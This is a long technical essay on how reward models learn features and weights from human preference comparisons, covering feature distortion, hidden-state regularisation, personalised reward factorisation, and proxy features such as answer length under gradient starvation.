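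If only w is penalised, training can lower the loss by enlarging the features, without improving the ranking. For example, doubling the feature difference from 1 to 2 lowers the best weight to 1.32 and the penalised loss from 0.31 to 0.16. The features would keep growing, so they need a limit too, such as a tanh output or weight decay on V.

The method is practical for a robot with five weights and 70 answers, but it suits language models less well. Every network step changes the features of every pair, so an exact solution would require recomputing them for the whole dataset. Solving on one batch at a time takes less computation, but with 2,000 features and 64 pairs, some w can almost always fit the batch perfectly, including any labelling errors.

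### The limit of training on frozen features

Ordinary gradient descent on w also never converges when frozen features make the data separable, but the direction of w does. Razin and colleagues use a 2018 result by Soudry and colleagues to show that this direction approaches the max-margin direction. This is the direction of the shortest vector u that satisfies u·Δφ ≥ 1 for every training pair, so the pairs that are hardest to separate determine it.

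Suppose that in two driving comparisons, the preferred trajectory differs from the rejected one by (−1.2, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.2) in speed and clearance. The shortest weight vector that scores each preferred trajectory at least 1 higher than the rejected one is about (−0.13, 0.93). With frozen features, gradient descent converges to this direction from (1, 2) or any other starting weights, so clearance ends up with seven times as much weight as speed, with the opposite sign. The starting weights therefore eventually stop affecting the ranking. But the error in the direction shrinks only logarithmically with the number of steps, so a reward model trained for a single pass may stop well short of the limit. In joint training, the effect of the starting weights can last, as in the example of accuracy and clarity.

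The limit also fits the results of the paraphrase experiment, in which models with a linear head did far better than implicit reward models. The max-margin direction alone ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for instruction-tuned language models and about 97% of them for base models. The limit fits these results even though the theorem assumes frozen features and one-token answers, and the experiments had neither.

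Razin and colleagues found that the linear-head models' advantage on chat did not carry over to mathematics and code. They trained linear-head and implicit models on 2,000 chat comparisons. On new chat comparisons, the linear-head models scored 75.2% and the implicit models 64.6%. On mathematics and code, the linear-head models averaged 62.1% and the implicit models 72.0%. Most of the reversal came from RewardBench's mathematics questions, where the linear-head models scored 51.3%, barely better than guessing, and the implicit models scored 73.7%. On a second mathematics test, both kinds scored about 59%. Evidently, features that group paraphrases together do not necessarily separate correct proofs from incorrect ones along the direction learned from chat.

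### What a random head does to pretrained features

With a random linear head on a pretrained language model, every pair starts with an error factor of about 0.5, even if suitable weights on the pretrained features would rank it correctly. Every pair therefore sends a large gradient into the network, in a direction set by the random weights. The weights then adapt to the changed features. On unfamiliar inputs the features have changed less, or differently, so the final weights fit them poorly.

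*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for two-layer linear networks with a squared-error loss. The proof uses the balance law of Du and colleagues, and assumes that the pretrained features are nearly ideal and that some test inputs vary in directions absent from the training data. If the head starts far from the ideal weights, it must change a lot to reach them, and by the balance law, the features of the training inputs must then change a lot too. If the head doesn't reach the ideal weights, it is wrong for the directions where the features haven't changed. In either case the model does poorly on some inputs. The result holds throughout training, so early stopping doesn't help.

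Their remedy is to fit the head with the features frozen, then train the whole network. They tested it on image classification, using six training sets and ten test sets whose images differed in kind from the training images, such as photographs for a classifier trained on sketches. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, random head | 85.1 | 59.3 |
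| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The effect varied a lot. For sketches, training the whole network gave 55.5% accuracy on shifted images, and fitting the head first raised this to 80.7%. On CIFAR-10.1, a close copy of the original CIFAR-10 test set, the two methods differed by only about one point, and training just the head was ten points worse than training the whole network. The measured distortion was also fairly small. On one dataset, training the whole network moved the features of familiar images only about 13% further than those of shifted images, though fitting the head first made both movements nearly 20 times smaller.

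Nobody seems to have published a test of head-first fitting on reward models. One complication is that, when the data are separable, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the weight vector gets longer. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports that the head grows considerably in the first stage under this loss. With a longer weight vector, smaller feature changes produce the same margin, which helps preserve the features, but the predicted probabilities can become too extreme. The paper corrects this by temperature scaling, which for a reward model means dividing all rewards by one constant.

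Starting the head at zero is a weaker remedy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends zero or very small weights for a value head, a similar layer that predicts future reward during reinforcement learning, because large random weights make the first predictions very inaccurate. In a reward model with a zero head, the first step moves w along the average feature difference, so from the second step the network trains against a direction based on the comparisons. But the head still has to grow, and the features change while it does. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues also covers zero heads, and in the accuracy and clarity example, starting at w = 0 instead of 0.1 again gives a final weight of 1.25.

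Starting values from a different training objective can also stall training. Cao and colleagues first trained a reward network on demonstrations with a squared-error loss. When they switched to the preference loss, the gradient fell almost to zero and the network stopped changing. The network's output may have saturated, or nearly all the margins may already have been large and positive. The size of the gradient alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

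### Keeping the hidden states useful

Instead of protecting the features by fitting the head first, designers can add a second loss that preserves them throughout training. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the language model's original output layer next to the new reward head. Both read the same hidden states. The total loss is

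(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss,

where the text loss is low if the original output layer still gives the preferred answer a high probability. A small α, such as 0.01, worked best. The preference loss pushes the features only along w, but predicting text depends on many other directions, so the second loss limits how far the hidden states can drift in those.

Yang and colleagues used the language model Gemma-2b-it to compare this method with ordinary training and with a frozen network. They tested on new pairs from Unified-Feedback, the training collection, and on HHH-Alignment, a differently constructed dataset that covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Accuracy is in per cent.

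| Training pairs | Test set | Frozen | Ordinary | With text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Unified-Feedback | 62.2 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| 8,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.9 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.8 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |

They cite the result for 8,000 pairs as evidence that a random head distorts pretrained features. This evidence is thin because HHH-Alignment has only about 220 comparisons, and the frozen model's advantage amounts to roughly eight of them. On their third test, MT-Bench, the frozen model scored 67.6% and the ordinary model 67.7%. Overfitting to a small dataset could also explain the gap.

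The frozen model's accuracy on Unified-Feedback barely changed between 8,000 and 400,000 pairs, even though its nonlinear head can build some new features from the fixed hidden states. The hidden states, not the amount of data, probably limited its accuracy.

The regularised models in the table also had a nonlinear head, while the ordinary ones had a linear head, so the text loss may not account for all of the improvement. Yang and colleagues gave both a linear head in their tests on RewardBench, and the regularised models still scored higher. With the larger model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, regularisation raised average accuracy from 68.2% to 78.3% when training on 40,000 pairs, and from 76.3% to 79.5% when training on 400,000.

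The method also helped when a language model was trained against the reward. A judge model preferred the resulting chatbot to one trained on the ordinary reward in 68% of cases for Gemma and 73% for Mistral, and preferred the other chatbot in 27% and 21%. The test used only 100 prompts, but these gaps are large. Yang and colleagues turned off the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which makes errors in the reward easier to exploit and probably widened the gaps.

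*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) preserves the hidden states more directly. Its method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model during training and penalises the squared distance between the two models' hidden states at every token of an answer. By default, it does this only at the last layer, whose output feeds the linear head. The penalty also removes much of the freedom to mix features, because mixing them would move the hidden states away from those of the copy.

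They trained reward models of 8 billion parameters on labels from much smaller ones, then tested them on preference comparisons collected by other teams. ANCHOR was best or tied in 41 of 60 tests against three other methods. They did not test it against the text loss of Yang and colleagues, so it is unclear which is better. ANCHOR can also fail. A Qwen model trained on one collection of helpfulness comparisons scored 2.6 points lower on another than the small model that supplied its labels.

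A well-fitted head doesn't prevent all damage to the features. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a leading reward model with an already trained head that was trained further on comparisons from one narrow domain. The features of sound and harmful answers moved closer together whatever the new comparisons rewarded. When 1,000 pairs rewarded harmful answers, the model's preferences also reversed in seven other domains. Since the head wasn't random, narrow data can evidently distort features by themselves, which is a reason to use a penalty such as ANCHOR even after fitting the head.

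### Matching the schedule to the data

With a few dozen answers and a handful of weights, solving for the weights before each feature step takes little compute and uses the answers efficiently. This method needs a penalty on the weights and a limit on the features, because even a small network can separate so few answers. Rare weight updates make sense if earlier data have already determined the weights well, as they had for the hand-coded features in the driving study. They are a poor choice for a weight that starts at a random value, because the features adapt to that value before the weight is updated.

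Freezing the features is safest when the pretrained model is strong and comparisons are scarce or noisy, because a frozen network cannot change to fit individual errors. Yang and colleagues' results for freezing were already mixed at 8,000 pairs, and at 40,000 the frozen model did worse on all three tests. Training the features will overtake freezing them at fewer pairs if the pretrained features miss something important. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that training the whole network could do better on images from a shifted distribution when they used weaker pretrained features.

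Fitting the weights first takes little compute because the network produces the features only once. It is a reasonable default for a pretrained model if a penalty or early stopping keeps the weights from growing without limit, though direct tests on reward models are lacking. It makes little sense for a network that starts from random values, like the Atari reward networks of Christiano and colleagues, because training soon replaces the features to which the weights were fitted.

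Joint steps are simplest and work best with many varied comparisons. If the features are pretrained, joint training should ideally include a text loss or an anchor. The variety of the comparisons matters as much as their number. In the example of accuracy and clarity, adding more pairs of the same kind would change nothing, but a modest number of pairs that differ in clarity would fix both wa and wb at 2. Every schedule that trains to the minimum would then learn the same reward.

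## Sharing features across many people's weights

Katz and colleagues trained a separate network for each of their 15 drivers, so no driver's feature benefited from the other drivers' answers. The alternative is to train one network on everybody's answers and give each person h their own weights. The reward of option x for that person is then

r_h(x) = w_h·φ_θ(x).

Personal weights can also fit disagreements that a single reward has to treat as noise. In the earlier example of a 60–40 split, one shared choice pleases at most 60% of people, but a system that knows each person's weights can please everyone. To learn these weights, the data only have to record which answers came from the same person.

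Three groups developed this model at about the same time: Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*; Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) in *LoRe*; and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), who call their method PReF, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*.

### One network, many directions

The joint loss is the average of

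−log σ(w_h·Δφ)

over all recorded comparisons, where w_h belongs to whoever made the choice. Bose and colleagues first average within each person, so that someone who answers often doesn't count for more.

Only person h's own answers change w_h. The network's gradient, however, averages −s·(J_A − J_B)ᵀw_h over everyone's pairs, so different people push the features in different directions. Suppose one person has weights (2, 0), another has (0, 2), and the model is undecided about a pair, so both error factors are 0.5. The first person picks A and the second picks B. Together they push the feature difference between A and B along

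0.5 × (2, 0) − 0.5 × (0, 2) = (1, −1).

Option A scores higher on the first feature, and B scores higher on the second. With a single weight vector, the two votes would cancel out.

The balance law also holds for many people. Let W be the matrix with one row of weights per person, and suppose again that the features are V·g(x). Under gradient flow, WᵀW − VVᵀ stays constant. If training starts from tiny values, VVᵀ therefore stays close to WᵀW, and the features can become as varied as the people's weights. With only one person, the features became near copies of one another.

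### What the answers determine about the features

Suppose two models, (W, φ) and (W′, φ′), give every person the same reward differences, so that WΔφ = W′Δφ′ for every pair. If the rows of W span all the feature dimensions, WᵀW has an inverse, and

Δφ = (WᵀW)⁻¹WᵀW′Δφ′.

The first model's feature differences are then a fixed linear function of the second's. This function is invertible if the rows of W′ also span the dimensions. With only one person, the loss determines a single combination of the features and does not constrain the others.

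The remaining linear freedom means that a single feature still has no fixed meaning. The loss gives no reason to expect each feature to match a criterion that people use, although Barreto and colleagues suggest reading features this way. Shenfeld and colleagues point out the ambiguity. To interpret their features, they ranked combinations of features by how much answers varied along them, then asked GPT-4 to label each combination from its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" closely resembled the traits used to generate the data.

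Bose and colleagues leave less freedom in the choice of features by requiring each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. If, in both models, every feature has at least one person who puts all their weight on it, then the matrix that converts one set of features into the other has no negative entries, and neither does its inverse. Its rows also add up to 1, so it can only reorder the features.

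The restriction barely limits what the model can represent if it may use an extra feature. For example, a person who likes long answers and one who dislikes them need weights of +1 and −1 on length. With non-negative weights, the model needs two features, length and its negative. In general, d + 1 features weighted this way can represent any bounded set of weight vectors in d dimensions. But no suitable weights exist for a new person whose tastes lie outside the range the features cover.

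### Why squared penalties favour shared directions

With too many features, the model can split into separate reward models. If there are as many features as people, each person can have a private feature, and then one person's comparisons don't improve predictions for anyone else. To prevent this, designers can limit the number of features or add the penalty (λ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖V‖²) to the loss.

To see what this penalty does, write person h's reward as u_h·g(x), with u_h = Vᵀw_h, and stack these vectors into the matrix U = WV. Many pairs W, V give the same U and the same rewards. The cheapest pair satisfies

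½(‖W‖² + ‖V‖²) = ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …,

where the ρ's are the singular values of U, the strengths of its separate directions. Their sum is called the nuclear norm.

The proof starts from the singular value decomposition U = PRQᵀ, where P and Q have perpendicular columns of length 1 and R has the ρ's on its diagonal. Setting W = P√R and V = √RQᵀ gives a penalty of exactly λ times their sum. No other pair does better, because

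ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … = trace(PᵀWVQ) ≤ ‖W‖·‖V‖ ≤ ½(‖W‖² + ‖V‖²).

With one person, U has a single row and the nuclear norm is |u|, as in the earlier result for a single reward.

Suppose 100 people each have a u_h of length 1, and their vectors are split evenly among k perpendicular directions. The nuclear norm is then √(100k), which is 10 if everyone shares one direction, 20 if there are four directions, and 100 if nobody shares. Because the norm is smaller when people share directions, the penalty favours a few common directions and can remove weak ones entirely.

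The nuclear-norm penalty also penalizes rare tastes more than common ones. If 99 people already share a direction, a hundredth person who shares it raises the norm by about 0.05, while one with a perpendicular taste raises it by 1. Fitting the second person's answers therefore has to lower the loss about 20 times as much to offset the penalty. Lu and Negahban used a nuclear-norm penalty to learn individual rankings in 2015, and LoRe builds on that line of work.

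### Joint training, then one small regression

Barreto and colleagues first train the network and the raters' weights together. When a new person arrives, they freeze the features and fit only that person's weights to a few answers. This second stage is logistic regression, so it is convex and needs little computation.

The joint loss printed in the paper as Equation 6 omits the logistic function. It takes the logarithm of the margin itself, which is undefined whenever the model ranks a pair wrongly. This is presumably a notation error, since the paper elsewhere defines the predicted probability with the logistic function and calls the second stage logistic regression.

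The paper also proves a bound on how far the average loss in the training data can be from the average loss over the whole population. With m raters who each give n answers, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

(1/3m)·[g + √(g² + 18gm(a/n + b))], where g = ln(2/δ).

Here a is how much the loss varies between one rater's answers, and b is how much the average loss varies between raters. The bound uses a loss rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Collecting more answers per rater shrinks only a/n, while adding raters shrinks the whole expression. The table shows this for the invented values a = 0.04 and b = 0.01, at 95% confidence.

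| Raters | Answers per rater | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0.062 |
| 60 | unlimited | 0.061 |
| 600 | 10 | 0.015 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 0.008 |

The first, third and fourth rows all use 6,000 answers. With only 60 raters, even unlimited answers barely help, because 60 people may not be typical of the population.

For a fixed number of answers, the bound is lowest when every answer comes from a newly drawn rater. Collecting answers this way would work badly for joint training, because the bound applies to one fixed model that already has weights for everybody. When training has to find the weights, it can fit a rater's single answer by setting w_h to a positive multiple of Δφ, whatever the features compute, as long as Δφ is not zero. Such an answer therefore gives almost no information about which features are good. Without a penalty or constraint, each rater should give clearly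 more answers than there are features. Barreto and colleagues extend the bound to the best model in a whole class by adding a term for the size of the class, and cover new people by treating the fit to their answers as part of the model.

### Thirteen attributes and 500 new people

For the main experiments, Barreto and colleagues built raters from 13 attributes that a program can compute, including an answer's length and its shares of adverbs, alliterations, and synonyms of words in the prompt. Each rater either likes or dislikes each attribute, so there are 8,192 possible raters. A rater always picks the answer with the higher total score. By default, a rater likes each attribute with probability 0.7.

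The network was Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google language model, with its final layer replaced by one output per reward feature. The researchers trained it on about 61,000 pairs of chatbot answers from the public UltraFeedback dataset, labelled by 60 simulated raters. It was never given the 13 attributes themselves. The researchers then drew 500 new people and measured how well the model with 32 features predicted their choices on test pairs.

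| Answers from each new person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A model with one reward shared by everybody reached 62.6%, which was better than personal weights learned from five answers but worse than those learned from ten. Accuracy also rose with the number of raters, as the bound suggests. When raters disagreed more, the shared reward lost accuracy, while the model with 32 or more features lost almost none.

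The new person supplies only ten answers, but training had already used 6,000 batches of 32 pairs, or about 3,200 labels from each of the 60 raters, nearly all on different pairs. The simulated people also suit the method because their tastes are weighted sums of a few attributes, as the method assumes.

Barreto and colleagues tested whether the better predictions also led to better choices of answers. For each prompt, both models picked the best of up to 40 answers from larger Gemma models. The simulated person preferred the personal model's pick more often, and the margin grew with the number of candidates.

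### Refitting a model trained on the average taste

Barreto and colleagues tested whether the gain comes just from fitting weights to each person, in which case any good features would do. They took the model trained without rater identities, froze its features and refitted its last layer to each new person's ten answers. The driving study lacked this kind of control.

| Model | Accuracy with ten answers |
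|---|---|
| One reward for everybody | 62.6% |
| The same model, last layer refitted | 62.9% |
| Features trained with personal weights | 70.5% |

The 99% confidence intervals are roughly ±2 points, so refitting made no detectable difference. Ten answers evidently did not reveal what was distinctive about a person when the features had been trained under a single weight vector.

This happens because raters like every attribute with the same probability, so their average taste is an equal sum of all 13. Training with one weight vector pushes the network to compute that sum, but not to represent length and adverbs separately. If the attributes vary independently and by similar amounts, a perfect model of the sum would agree with a typical new person about 64% of the time. The shared reward was already close to that limit, and doing better requires representing the attributes separately.

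Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without rater identities cannot capture the variation between people, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this. The refitted layer had 1,024 weights, compared with 32 in the personal model. Gradient descent can move a weight vector only along the feature differences in the comparisons, so ten comparisons allow at most ten directions out of 1,024. A Gemma model's hidden state very probably still encodes the length of a response, but ten comparisons may be too few to find the direction that encodes it. A fairer test would compress the old features to 32 dimensions first, or use many more comparisons.

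In LoRe, Bose and colleagues froze a reward model trained without rater identities and learned only a linear map from its 4,096 embedding entries to a few shared features. Refitting the frozen model's last layer could therefore also produce any personal reward that LoRe can. LoRe still predicted new people's choices much better than a single reward did, so the frozen features, at least in that reward model, already contained useful information about individual tastes. Training on many people's answers identified a few directions in the embedding that carry this information.

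Reducing the number of personal weights is not enough by itself. Barreto and colleagues also tried freezing Gemma and refitting a small network along with the new people's weights. This reached 55% at best with ten answers and 57% with a hundred, probably because it had too many parameters to fit.

### LoRe, PReF and a variational version

The methods differ mainly in how they start and constrain the two factors.

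| Method | Where the features come from | Constraint on the weights | How a new person gets weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues | a language model, trained throughout | none beyond the number of features | logistic regression |
| LoRe | a linear map on a frozen reward model | non-negative, adding up to 1 | the same regression with that constraint |
| PReF | a network started from a factorisation of the answers | squared penalty | penalised regression on chosen questions |
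| Variational version | a language model, trained throughout | non-negative, adding up to 1 | one pass through an encoder |

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets. The people in PersonalLLM are simulated, each as a mixture of ten existing reward models. Reddit TLDR contains the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, with 40 workers divided equally between training and testing. PRISM contains conversations and ratings from 1,500 participants in 75 countries. The table gives accuracy on people who were not in the training data.

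| Dataset | Answers per new person | One reward for everybody | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit TLDR, 100 answers per training worker | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit TLDR, 150 answers per training worker | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM result is the least informative, because the simulated people combine the ten reward models with non-negative weights that add up to 1, exactly as LoRe assumes. The other two datasets involve real people. On Reddit, LoRe's lead shrank from 6.2 to 2.4 points when each training worker gave 50% more answers, so part of the larger gap may come from how well the two models learn from little data.

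The ten-point gain on PRISM is striking, since four answers provide little information about a person. Some of the gain may come from better shared features, which would help even if everyone had the same weights. The main results do not include a model with learned features and one set of weights for everyone, which would separate the effect of better features from the effect of individual weights.

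Shenfeld and colleagues found that the results of optimisation depended heavily on the random starting values. They therefore put people's choices in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each pair, and use its singular value decomposition to set the initial weights and features. Suppose two people always choose the longer answer and two always choose the shorter one. If the table records these choices as +1 and −1, the decomposition gives a single direction, with the same weight for the first two people and its negative for the other two. Gradient descent on the preference loss then refines the initial weights and features.

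Without the decomposition, results varied much more between training runs, especially for new people. Removing the squared penalty on the weights also made the results less stable. But that penalty applies only to the weights, so it does not produce the nuclear norm. As with a single weight vector, training can avoid the penalty by shrinking W and enlarging V unless something also limits the features.

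The decomposition also needs several people to judge the same pair, and most datasets lack such overlap. PRISM lacks it too, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate the participants and produce 50 judgements per prompt.

PReF chooses which questions to ask each new person. It uses the curvature matrix of the logistic regression loss to find the combination of weights that the person's answers so far leave most uncertain, then generates two chatbot responses that differ mainly along that combination. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones. When the number of answers was fixed at 40, using more than six features brought little further gain.

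Twenty-eight real volunteers each answered 15 questions, then chose 15 times between a standard GPT-4o answer and a version adapted to their estimated weights. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The features came entirely from simulated people, which makes the result more impressive. However, the volunteers did not compare their own version with one adapted to somebody else, so some of the preference may be for changes that most people would like.

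Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, object that LoRe and PReF estimate each person's weights in isolation and ignore how uncertain those weights are. The second point is only partly fair to PReF, which uses uncertainty to choose its questions. In their method, an encoder turns a person's answers into a bell-shaped distribution over a space of tastes. Each reward feature also has a distribution in this space, initialised at random. A feature gets a larger weight the closer its distribution is to the person's, in both centre and width. A penalty keeps the features' distributions apart.

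The method also reduces a pair's margin when the features disagree about it. If μ is the weighted average of the feature differences and v is their weighted variance, the margin becomes

μ / √(1 + πv/8).

For weights of (0.5, 0.5) and feature differences of (3, −1), μ is 1 and v is 4. The margin falls from 1 to about 0.62, and the predicted probability from 73% to 65%. v measures disagreement between features, although Lee and colleagues describe the reduction as allowing for uncertainty. Someone known to care equally about two things therefore gets the same reduction as someone about whom little is known.

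They report higher accuracy than LoRe and PReF on PersonalLLM, Reddit TLDR and PRISM, for both familiar and new people. Their base model differs from the one in the original LoRe tests, and they train all 0.6 billion of its parameters, so the gain may not carry over to a large frozen reward model.

### Simulated raters and shared correlations

Much of the evidence comes from simulated raters. The 13-attribute raters make no errors and their preferences never change, whereas a real person's few answers reflect both taste and carelessness, so the weights learned for that person can fit the careless errors.

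Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models as raters, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM. They trained on all but one rater and adapted to the held-out one using 50 of its answers. Their model matched or beat both the shared reward and the refitted one in most cases. But each rater averages over many people, and they kept only pairs on which at least three raters disagreed with the majority. They conjecture that their model would have a larger advantage with real individuals. Individuals do differ more than averages, but their answers are also noisier.

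Even accurate personal reward models may be hard to optimise. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained simulated robots for scripted users and found that some users' reward models were much harder to optimise than others.

Adding raters also does not remove a correlation that is present in all of their data. Suppose that in every pair, the more accurate answer is also longer by a proportional amount. After rescaling, a feature that measures length then fits each person's choices as well as one that measures accuracy. Each new rater adds a weight vector, but if all the raters judge pairs of this kind, the loss is still the same whether the model learns the intended feature or the proxy.

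## How joint training can fit choices with the wrong features

If the more accurate answer is always also the longer one, length predicts the recorded choices even though people care about accuracy. Length is then a proxy feature, and accuracy is the intended feature, which should determine the reward. A reward model that relies on a proxy can rank nearly all held-out comparisons correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour when the proxy and the intended feature no longer occur together.

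### Misleading choices, missing contrasts and biased training

Sometimes the choices themselves are misleading. Someone who knows little about wool may choose a confident answer that recommends washing it in hot water over a hesitant one that correctly warns against this. A model that predicts this choice has learned to reward confidence. It has fitted the data correctly, so better features or longer training would only help it reproduce the person's error.

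In other cases the choices are sound, but the pairs don't separate the features. For example, the more accurate answer may always be the longer one. Adding a few pairs that compare a short, accurate answer with a long, inaccurate one would help distinguish accuracy from length.

Training can also favor the proxy even when the pairs include contrasts that separate it from the right feature. The same comparisons would then give a better reward with different starting values, different step sizes or a longer run. This is the only fault that depends on how the features and weights train together. Freezing the features avoids it when the loss has a single finite minimum, but misleading choices and missing contrasts affect frozen features just as much.

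### A head start for the proxy

A model with two inputs is enough to show the bias. Its reward is

r = w₁a₁x₁ + w₂a₂x₂,

where x₁ is a proxy, such as the length of an answer, and x₂ is the visible trace of the intended feature. People choose by accuracy, but the network detects only an imperfect sign of it, such as whether the steps of an answer agree with one another. The network's parameters are a₁ and a₂, the reward weights are w₁ and w₂, and all four start at 0.1.

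The two options in every pair differ by 1 on each input. The proxy matches the preference in 95% of pairs and the trace matches it in 80%, and their exceptions are independent. The two inputs therefore disagree in 23% of pairs, so the data contain plenty of pairs that contrast them.

Early in training, the error factor s is close to 0.5 for every pair. The average of s·Δx is then 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45 for the proxy and 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30 for the trace. Under gradient flow, w₁ grows at the rate 0.45a₁ and a₁ at the rate 0.45w₁. Since they start equal, both are 0.1e^(0.45t) at time t. The same reasoning applies to w₂ and a₂, so the two products are

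w₁a₁ = 0.01e^(0.9t) and w₂a₂ = 0.01e^(0.6t).

At time 4 they are about 0.37 and 0.11, so the proxy counts 3.3 times as much as the trace.

If a₁ and a₂ are frozen at 0.1, the weights grow linearly: w₁ = 0.1 + 0.045t and w₂ = 0.1 + 0.03t. At time 4 the ratio of the products is about 1.3, and it cannot exceed 1.5 while s stays near 0.5. The frozen model learns more slowly, but that does not explain its lower ratio, which is still only 1.48 when its proxy product reaches 0.37. In joint training, each product grows in proportion to its own size, so a small advantage in the data compounds.

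These figures were calculated with s fixed at 0.5. In a full run, s falls as the margins grow, so both products change more slowly. Solving the equations numerically gives the following trajectory.

| Time | Proxy product | Intended product | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 5.5 |
| 24 | 2.7 | 0.91 | 3.0 |
| Convergence | 2.94 | 1.39 | 2.1 |

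The values at convergence are the correct log odds, log(0.95/0.05) and log(0.80/0.20). Frozen features lead to the same two products, so training to convergence removes the difference between the two methods when the data are not separable. The proxy still has about twice the influence of the trace because it predicts the choices better, and training alone cannot correct this imbalance.

Held-out accuracy does not show any of this. The proxy's product is larger throughout, so the model always ranks a pair as the proxy does, and its accuracy is 95% at time 4, at time 9 and at convergence. The held-out loss does improve, from about 0.21 at time 9 to 0.16 at the end, so a designer who watches the loss would continue training, while one who stops when accuracy levels off would stop far too early.

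The ratio determines how much of the intended feature a system that optimises the reward will give up for a longer answer. At time 9, making an answer one unit longer raises the reward as long as it lowers the intended feature's trace by less than 5.5 units. At convergence, the limit is 2.1 units.

### When the gap persists

Early stopping preserves the gap. Language-model reward models usually train for at most one pass over the data, and training may end while the ratio is still far above its final value. How far above it is depends on the learning rate and the initial features.

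On separable data, the gap can persist however long training lasts. Suppose that in every pair the preferred option is higher by 1.5 on the proxy and by 1 on the intended feature. With frozen features, the ratio of the products again stays below 1.5. With joint training from 0.1, by the time every pair has reached a margin of 5, the product is 3.0 for the proxy and 0.45 for the intended feature, so the ratio is 6.7. No finite weights minimize the loss, so the margins keep growing and the ratio grows without limit.

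The pairs in this second example contain no conflicts between the features, so they also lack contrasts. But a large network can end up in much the same situation even when the data contain conflicts. If it memorises the 5% of pairs in which the proxy fails, those pairs no longer push the model towards the intended feature, which is what brought the ratio back down to 2.1.

### Gradient starvation

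The proxy also slows the intended feature directly. In the first example, the average of s·Δx for the trace falls from 0.30 at the start to about 0.065 at time 9. By then the proxy ranks most pairs correctly by a comfortable margin, so those pairs have small error factors. As a result, the intended feature trains at about a fifth of its original relative rate.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In its simplified model, one feature appears in every example of a class and another appears in only some. The network soon learns to classify the examples that contain both by using the frequent feature, which leaves little gradient for learning the rare one.

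In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) analysed the effect for the cross-entropy loss. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them. The network now relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, so its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

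They formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first in the data lowers the trained model's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two weakly coupled features of unequal strength, in a network so wide that its behaviour is nearly linear in its parameters. Such a network's features hardly change during training, so starvation does not require joint training. Joint training makes it worse by letting the stronger feature grow exponentially before the error factors shrink.

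Pezeshki and colleagues note that starvation can prevent overfitting when the dominant feature is also the right one for new data. Their theory concerns classification in general, not preference comparisons specifically, although the loss depends on the margin in the same way in both cases.

If the intended feature shows up mainly in pairs of nearly identical answers, the small distances between the two answers' features, which Xie and colleagues studied, weaken its gradient further, even while s is large.

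### Accurate reward models that trained bad robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tests how well held-out accuracy predicts behaviour in three simulated tasks with a known true reward. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

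The researchers trained a policy on the true reward, then replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, so the trajectories varied widely in quality. They compared every pair within sets of 40, 120 and 324 trajectories, giving 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. They labeled the pairs without error using the true reward, so mistaken preferences cannot explain the results. They trained a network with two hidden layers to learn the reward from these comparisons, stopping when the validation loss no longer improved. They then trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

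| Task | Comparisons | Held-out accuracy | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | −13.3 | 4.0% |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 96.2% | −11.9 | 5.3% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | −42.7 | 10.0% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | −153.0 | 5.7% |
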